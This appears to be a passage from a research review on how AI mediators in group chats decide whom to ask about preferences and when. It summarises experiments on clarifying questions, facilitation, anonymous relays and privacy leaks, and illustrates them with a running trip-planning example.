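Survey respondents also answer alone, while colleagues hear one another. Suppose Dev is equally likely to be happy with a date or to object to it and, as in the earlier estimate of how much his "fine" revealed, that 90 per cent of people who are happy and 60 per cent of those who object would reply "fine" in front of the group. The expected information gain from asking him then falls from 1 bit, if he were sure to answer honestly, to 0.09. The value of asking him to choose between 12 and 19 June falls from 0.23 to about 0.06. A system that assumes honest answers would keep choosing Dev as the most informative person to ask while learning very little from him.

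People may also shape their answers to steer the result. *Lie on the Fly* (2019) points out that research on choosing questions traditionally assumes truthful voters, and studies what happens when voters answer strategically as they are questioned step by step. Similarly, the order of questions matters in a chat because Ben can see Ana's answer before deciding how firmly to insist on a date.

### Stopping when no answer would change the decision

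A system can ask fewer questions by measuring its uncertainty about which option will win instead of about the participants' preferences. Dery's *Preference Elicitation for Group Decisions Using Voting Theory* gives the example of an admissions committee with too many files to read. Applicants with very high or very low marks don't need a second reader, so the committee should spend its time on those in the middle and choose which member reads which file.

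Dery's system asks one person at a time either to rate one item or to compare two. One version picks the person and item that should most reduce the entropy of the result. Another finds the item most likely to win and asks the person likely to give it the highest score. *Reaching a joint decision with minimal elicitation of voter preferences* explains that finding the smallest set of questions in advance is computationally intractable, so both versions choose one question at a time.

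Questioning stops once there is a necessary winner, an option that wins whatever the missing answers are. In Dery's experiments, which included ratings of films, sushi, pubs and restaurants, this could cut the information needed by more than half.

*The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) applies the same idea to individual voters. Its algorithm asks people for their favourite option, then their second favourite, and so on, but stops questioning anyone who has ranked every option that can still win. If only 12 and 19 June can still win and everyone except Dev has ranked both, any further question about dates should go to him.

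In an election decided by first choices, asking every voter for their favourite takes at most about twice as many questions as someone who already knew the answers would need to prove the result. No method can guarantee a better ratio, so some extra questions are unavoidable.

Waiting for a necessary winner can take too long. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) describes the common criticism that no option may meet such a strict test. It also explains an alternative called minimax regret, in which the system works out the most by which each option could fall short of the true winner, then picks the option with the smallest worst case.

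Suppose the system knows everything about the trip except how Dev values the two dates. Each value could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the date has a weight of 0.6 for him, so his utility for the two trips could differ by up to 0.60 in either direction. The other three would together lose 0.14 by moving from 12 June to 19 June. The worst case for the 12th is therefore a loss of 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46, if Dev loves the 19th and hates the 12th. The worst case for the 19th is a loss of 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74, if he feels the opposite. If the system could ask no more questions, it would pick the 12th because its worst case is smaller, and would be wrong. A group that accepts a possible loss of 0.5 could choose without asking Dev, but one that accepts only 0.1 should ask him.

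The example also shows that whoever controls the questions has some control over the result. If Ana wanted the 12th, she could get it by making sure nobody asked Dev.

Current models are quite good at applying an exact stopping rule, but tend to ask when they don't need to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act*, gave models 4,320 short problems about dividing objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. The correct response depended on three conditions:

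- If one option is acceptable under every possible preference, the model should choose it.
- If every case has a solution but no single option works in all of them, the model should ask the question that decides between them.
- If no option meets the requirements, the model should propose the cheapest permitted change to them.

The last condition matters because asking more questions can't fix an impossible request. If everyone insisted on the coast, Chloe couldn't pay more than 200 euros, and the cheapest house there cost 220, learning more about Ben's taste in beaches would not help.

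GPT-6 Astra chose the right response in 92.6 per cent of cases. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where the model could already have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

Li and colleagues improved accuracy more by specifying what the answer had to contain than by reminding the model that asking might be unnecessary. On a subset of the problems, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.6 per cent when the prompt described the required response exactly, and to 97.6 per cent when the model also had to supply evidence, such as a suitable action under each possible preference. A mediator could do the same by listing the best date for each answer Dev might give. If the same date is best for every answer, the mediator doesn't need to ask.

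These problems gave every known preference exactly and usually left out just one detail. In a chat, the system must first infer the preferences, so if it misreads Dev, it might wrongly conclude that his answer couldn't matter.

### Weighing a question against acting now

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method for conversations where nobody has written the preferences down. Their system, REVOIR, helps one user with an ambiguous request. At each turn it does the following:

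1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. The model drafts a few questions. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under each guess, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good its next action would then be.
3. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
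4. It asks the best question only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting immediately. Otherwise it acts.

The calculation therefore also determines when to stop asking, so the system needs no fixed limit on uncertainty. If the method measured the certainty of its guesses instead of the quality of the result, it would maximise expected information gain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. With the small Llama 3.1 8B model, both had similar correctness scores after about two questions (0.537 and 0.526 out of 1). REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after 5.6 questions, while the information-gain version asked as many as nine without scoring above 0.540.

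They also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, in which a simulated household robot makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Here the system assigned probabilities either to six complete preference profiles or to each individual preference. The results below are for simulated people whose profiles the system had not seen, with Llama 3.1 70B as the language model.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
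|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences and example profiles | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asking | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knowing the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

When REVOIR tracked each preference separately, it did almost as well as a model that always asked, with about a tenth as many questions. But with complete profiles and no examples, it did no better than prompting. So calculating the value of information wasn't enough, and most of the gain depended on how the system represented its beliefs. All six profiles can easily be wrong about the milk, but a separate probability for milk can change without affecting anything else.

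The comparison isn't exact, because REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could also ask while cooking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider this a disadvantage for REVOIR. Llama 3.1 70B is also far behind current models, which might gain less over plain prompting.

Stronger reasoning does not seem to produce good questions automatically. On the ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4 mini asked for very little clarification when it could reason for longer. Li and colleagues found that newer models instead asked too readily, although the prompts in that study listed asking as a possible response, which may have encouraged it. Comparing the value of asking with the value of acting is safer than relying on the model's default behavior.

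### What changes with several users

REVOIR has only one user, so it can judge an action by how well it serves that person. A system serving a group first has to decide how to combine people's preferences, and this affects which questions are worth asking. Dery compared a majority strategy with least misery, which judges an option by the group's least satisfied member, and found that the choice of strategy changed how many questions the system needed. Under least misery, one very low rating can rule an option out, so it makes sense to look for the person most likely to give one.

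Each additional person also multiplies the number of combinations of profiles to consider. Four people with five possible profiles each give 625 combinations. Scoring each person's profiles separately reduces this to 20 profiles, but it assumes that learning about one person reveals nothing about another. That assumption is wrong if, for example, Dev usually agrees with whatever Ana wants.

Corrections are also less dependable. When REVOIR's user could correct a bad answer, the system asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, because answering was also a way to learn. With Llama 3.1 8B and the tightest word limit, it averaged 1.0 questions and 1.3 corrections, compared with 1.9 questions when the user couldn't correct it. A mediator using this strategy would propose 12 June and wait for objections. Dev would say "fine" again, so the mediator should expect to learn less from a proposal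 when someone is likely to hide an objection.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which could matter more in a group than it did in the surveys. Suppose moving to a new date would make Ana and Ben worse off by 0.5 in total, while Chloe and Dev would each gain 0.3 if they dislike the current date. Each has a 50 per cent chance of disliking it. If Dev says he does, the expected gain from moving is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, which is still less than 0.5, so his answer alone would not justify the move, and neither would Chloe's. A system that values one answer at a time would therefore give each question a value of zero and stop asking, although two objections would justify the move. It can avoid this by also estimating the value of small sets of questions, which is easy with four people.

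A question in a group chat takes up everyone's time, because three people read it even when it is meant for the fourth. They may also benefit from the answer. If Dev explains that 12 June is his daughter's birthday, Ana might stop wanting that date herself. REVOIR's calculation assumes that an answer changes only what the system knows, so it would miss this benefit. The burden on Dev of answering is harder to put into numbers, and depends on when the system asks him and who can see his reply.

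## Asking questions in a live group

Suppose the system has calculated that it should ask Dev about the weekend. It still has to decide when to ask, whether to name him, whether the others can see the exchange, and how to tell them what he said.

| Choice | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Ask everyone in public | "Which of the three weekends would each of you pick?" |
| Ask Dev in public | "Dev, which of the three weekends would you pick?" |
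| Ask Dev in private | "Is there a weekend you'd rather avoid? I won't pass this on without your permission." |
| Report his answer with his name | "Dev would prefer the 19th." |
| Report it without his name | "One of you would prefer the 19th." |
| Turn it into a new question | "Would the 19th suit everyone as well as the 12th?" |

### Choosing the moment

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroupGPT* that speaking too early disrupts a conversation and speaking too late is less useful. In the trip chat, a question to Dev after turn 4 would interrupt while Chloe was waiting for Ana to tell her the price. A question after turn 10 would require Dev to contradict his own "fine". The best moment is probably after turn 7, while Ana is looking for a cheaper house and before anyone has proposed a complete deal.

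A fixed timer would go off at that moment only by luck. Shen and colleagues instead trained a small model to read the latest messages and choose one of six actions: staying silent, giving emotional support, making suggestions, correcting facts, adding background or smoothing the tone. A larger model writes a message only when the small one chooses an action other than silence. The training data came from nearly 50 real group chats, with labels that GPT-4o proposed and people checked. None of the actions is specifically for asking people what they want, so the small model could learn when to speak without learning when to ask Dev.

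*Learning to GUIDE the Group* describes a facilitator that learned its own rules. The researchers recorded 144 groups of three, each of which discussed a policy, negotiated how to divide real money, and chose a charity to receive a donation. In these 432 conversations, the facilitator followed prompts that the researchers had written for each task. A language model then studied most of the conversations, along with the participants' ratings and the outcomes, and gradually built up a list of 53 rules. They included:

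- stay silent while people are exchanging messages quickly
- hold back after one member asks another a question
- put one focused question to one person
- invite quieter members to speak
- don't recheck an agreement the group has already made

These rules would have kept the facilitator quiet after turn 4 and supported asking Dev a question later. But the last rule would probably have stopped it from questioning his "fine". The paper acknowledges that following the learned rules sometimes means accepting a quick consensus that deserves another question. A sensible exception would be to check once with anyone who has accepted a deal without stating their own preference.

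The researchers then tried the learned rules with 154 new groups of three, who did the same tasks in 462 conversations.

| Average result | Researchers' prompts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Facilitator words per conversation | 203 | 144 |
| Friction and anger, from 1 to 5 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort speaking up, from 1 to 5 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88% | 84% |
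| Groups with a valid division of the money | 85% | 77% |

The facilitator wrote less and participants reported less friction. The falls in the last two rows could be due to chance, but a real drop of eight points would matter. The researchers ran the two sets of conversations as separate studies instead of assigning groups at random, and the second set of participants expected less of an AI facilitator from the start. Every group had a facilitator, so the results only compare two styles of facilitation. Two of the tasks involved personal preferences, but the researchers didn't measure whether the facilitator found out what people wanted.

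### Hidden-profile experiments

Other experiments do include groups without a facilitator, and many use a task called a hidden profile. The group must choose the best of several options, but each member sees only some of the facts. The facts everyone sees make a weaker option look attractive, and the group can identify the best one only by combining what individual members know.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave this task to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, each of them good, bad or neutral. The researchers scored a city by adding a point for each good fact and subtracting one for each bad fact. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But on the facts each member was given, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city 1 or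 2, so all five began with a reason to prefer the wrong city.

The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either an ordinary participant or GPT-4o, who had none of the facts. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

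| Share of groups | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| The facts it shared favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o shared about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, but they didn't choose the best city significantly more or less often. The last row suggests why. Adding up their shared facts would have led 63 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o to the best city, but only 23 per cent chose it. Across all the groups, choices were more closely associated with facts about the runner-up, which everyone had favoured at first, than with facts about the other cities. A mediator could have the same problem if Dev reveals his objection after the others are attached to 12 June.

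*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success. 138 groups of three each chose one of three candidates for a university post. After new messages, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for a different candidate. It wrote the highest-scoring kind of message if the score was above 70 out of 100, but discarded the message if somebody posted while it was writing. In some groups GPT-5 wrote to everyone, and in others privately to each member.

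| Average result | No facilitator | Private messages | Group messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members chose the best candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Facts shared about the best candidate that only one member had held | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both kinds of facilitation led to more correct decisions. Only the group messages led members to share significantly more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, although the difference between the two kinds of facilitation could be due to chance. Even the groups that received these messages left out most of the six facts.

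The better timing may explain why this facilitator improved decisions and the earlier one did not, but the experiments differed in other ways. The newer facilitator used a stronger model, worked with smaller groups and argued against early agreement. Its task was also easier in one important respect, because each member's facts favoured a different candidate. One person in every group therefore began with evidence for the right choice, whereas nobody did in the city task.

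Success also required agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with either kind of facilitation as without it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last member to join the other two. That helps when the other two are right, but in a decision about personal preferences it could lead Dev to say "fine" again.

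The main reason for caution in applying these results to preferences is that a hidden profile measures how well people pool facts when everyone wants the group to find the right answer. Córdova and colleagues paid all three members a bonus for finding it, so no one gained by holding back. Dev knows a fact that the others lack, his daughter's birthday, but telling them means asking three people to change their plans for him. He might stay silent even in a group that would share every fact about a job candidate. Córdova and colleagues also leave open whether their facilitator would help with decisions that have no correct answer.

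### Naming one person

In the city experiment, GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators. This may be why more people contributed, although the researchers didn't test its effect separately. One participant wrote that the facilitator "reminded me to start sharing more", while another felt "a bit pressured" because it "singled me out".

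Naming Dev makes the question harder for him to overlook, but it also draws attention to him. "Dev, we haven't heard from you" points out his silence to the group, and he can end the discomfort by typing "fine" again. "Dev, which of the three weekends would you pick?" is easier to answer, and it's harder for him to reply with empty agreement. In GroupTravelBench, the models could question travellers by name without embarrassing them because the travellers were simulated.

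The system could also ask everyone the same question in a poll that hides the answers until all four have voted. Dev would not stand out, and nobody could adjust their answer to match Ana's. But the other three would have to answer a question mainly meant for him, and he might still choose 12 June if the poll showed names.

A facilitator that questions only some people can also seem unfair. In the *GUIDE* study, one participant complained that the facilitator using the researchers' prompts had followed up with "just one or two" people instead of everyone. Over a longer conversation, a system could avoid this by asking each member about the subject where their answer would help most, such as the price for Chloe and the date for Dev.

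Even a welcome question interrupts people. In the city experiment, GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators. Participants rated GPT-4o better at encouraging people to share and at summarising, but also more distracting, and some felt rushed. The whole trip chat is 110 words, so a 79-word message would overwhelm it. A system can use fewer than ten words to ask Dev to choose a weekend.

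### Asking in private

Dev's answer in the group chat may be polite rather than honest. The earlier estimate assumed that 60 per cent of people who object to a date would still say "fine" in front of the others. If asking privately reduced that share to 20 per cent, the expected information gain would rise from 0.09 to 0.40 bits. None of the experiments described here measured how much privacy changes that share.

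The hiring experiment doesn't settle whether to ask people privately. Its facilitator messaged participants individually but encouraged them to speak in the shared chat, an approach that would spare Dev a public prompt but still require a public answer. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private prompts worked better than public ones. In their own experiment the two worked equally well, and participants rated the group facilitator higher on seven of eight questions. Some who received private messages disliked that each member was getting different ones.

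Privacy also keeps useful information, such as the birthday, from the group. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* that people should state their preferences mainly to one another, with the system helping the discussion. They recognise that people may conform when others are listening, but warn that hiding names could reduce trust in the system.

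A reasonable compromise is for the system to ask Dev privately, then let him choose whether to raise the matter himself, have the system raise it, or leave it alone. Before he answers, he needs to know who will see his reply. If the system promises privacy and later announces his objection, he has good reason not to answer honestly again.

### Passing on an objection anonymously

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test of a system that passed on private objections. Lee, Hwang and colleagues recruited 96 people in South Korea and split them into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. The seniors could decide whether the junior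 should receive a bonus, which gave the junior a reason not to annoy them.

Every group had one discussion without AI and one with GPT-4o, which joined in after every eight messages. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted only its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this feature, so they couldn't tell when one of GPT-4o's messages came from the junior.

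| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Anonymous relay as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay let the juniors object without being identified, and one senior thought the AI's apparent support had encouraged the junior to speak. The juniors typed more text than in the discussions without AI, about 709 characters compared with 578, but the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The number of messages hardly changed.

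The drawbacks were clearer. Juniors felt less safe and less influential when they could use the relay. Seniors often dismissed what the AI posted. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when seniors ignored the AI's own counterargument, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior saw the group dismiss their view and couldn't claim it without giving up their anonymity. Some participants also disliked waiting for the AI's turn or found its wording too formal. Across the experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

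Only 12 juniors used the relay, and they were playing a role with an assigned preference. The results might differ in a workplace where open disagreement could get someone fired. The results still show that an anonymous channel is not enough if the group can ignore the messages sent through it.

Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender preview, edit and approve the message, and choose when it appears. They also suggest requiring the group to respond to a counterpoint before deciding. For Dev, the system could draft "Would the 19th suit everyone as well as the 12th?" and send it only if he approves. This question doesn't reveal that anyone objects, and every member has to answer it. It could also show how little the other three would mind moving. Unlike the relay in the experiment, it doesn't present Dev's opinion as the system's own.

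### Keeping a private answer private

The system also must not accidentally reveal Dev's reason. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this risk with 562 artificial workplace group chats. In each chat, an assistant spoke for one member of a 20-person team. Its notes combined a sensitive fact, such as a health condition, with practical information it needed to answer a colleague's question. A good answer used the practical information without revealing the sensitive fact.

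The researchers compared a reply that only one colleague would see with one that the whole group would see. In both cases, the instructions said who should not learn the sensitive fact.

| Model | Leaks in private replies | Leaks in group replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Six of the seven models tested, all but Llama 3.1 8B, leaked more in the group than in one-to-one conversations. Testing only one-to-one conversations would therefore make most of these models look safer than they are. Without the instruction about who should not know, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0 per cent of its group replies. A strict privacy prompt cut this to 9.3 per cent, but it also cut the share of replies that used the practical information from 82.0 to 65.8 per cent.

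Lack of understanding explained only some of the leaks. When asked separately, the strongest models could often identify who was in the chat and what was suitable to share, but they revealed the information anyway. A safer program could store Dev's private answer separately and give the model that writes to the group only what he has agreed to share, so that his privacy would not depend on the model's discretion. If he allows the system to mention his preference but not his reason, that model would receive "prefers 19 June" and nothing about a birthday.

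A mediator may have more secrets to protect than the assistants in this test, which each held one person's. If all four colleagues each tell it a secret, it has to keep each one from three people, which makes 12 possible leaks. Shen and colleagues also use a small model to remove personal details from messages before a cloud service processes them. This keeps Dev's details from the company that runs the service, but it doesn't stop the system from telling Ana something he said in private.

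### Checking the plan after a question

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received one immediately. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions.

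| Average result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Answering questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations. They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60 per cent) than when it was elsewhere (43 per cent). In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves and followed the answer, but recommended a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline. Users may have assumed that because the assistant had asked about installation, it had dealt with everything related to it.

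This experiment involved one person at a time, so the effect it found may differ in groups. The risk could be greater in a group, because Ana, Ben and Chloe might also check less carefully after seeing the system question Dev. Suppose the system asks Chloe whether she would rather pay in advance or on arrival, follows her answer, and books a house she can't afford. She might miss the price because the system seemed to have dealt with the cost.

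Showing each person's requirements beside the plan would make such mistakes easier to find. Before booking, the system could list "Ben: not 5 June" and "Chloe: near 200 euros" next to the plan's date and price, and ask each person to check their own line. Dev's line would contain only what he had agreed to share, and would stay blank if he had shared nothing.
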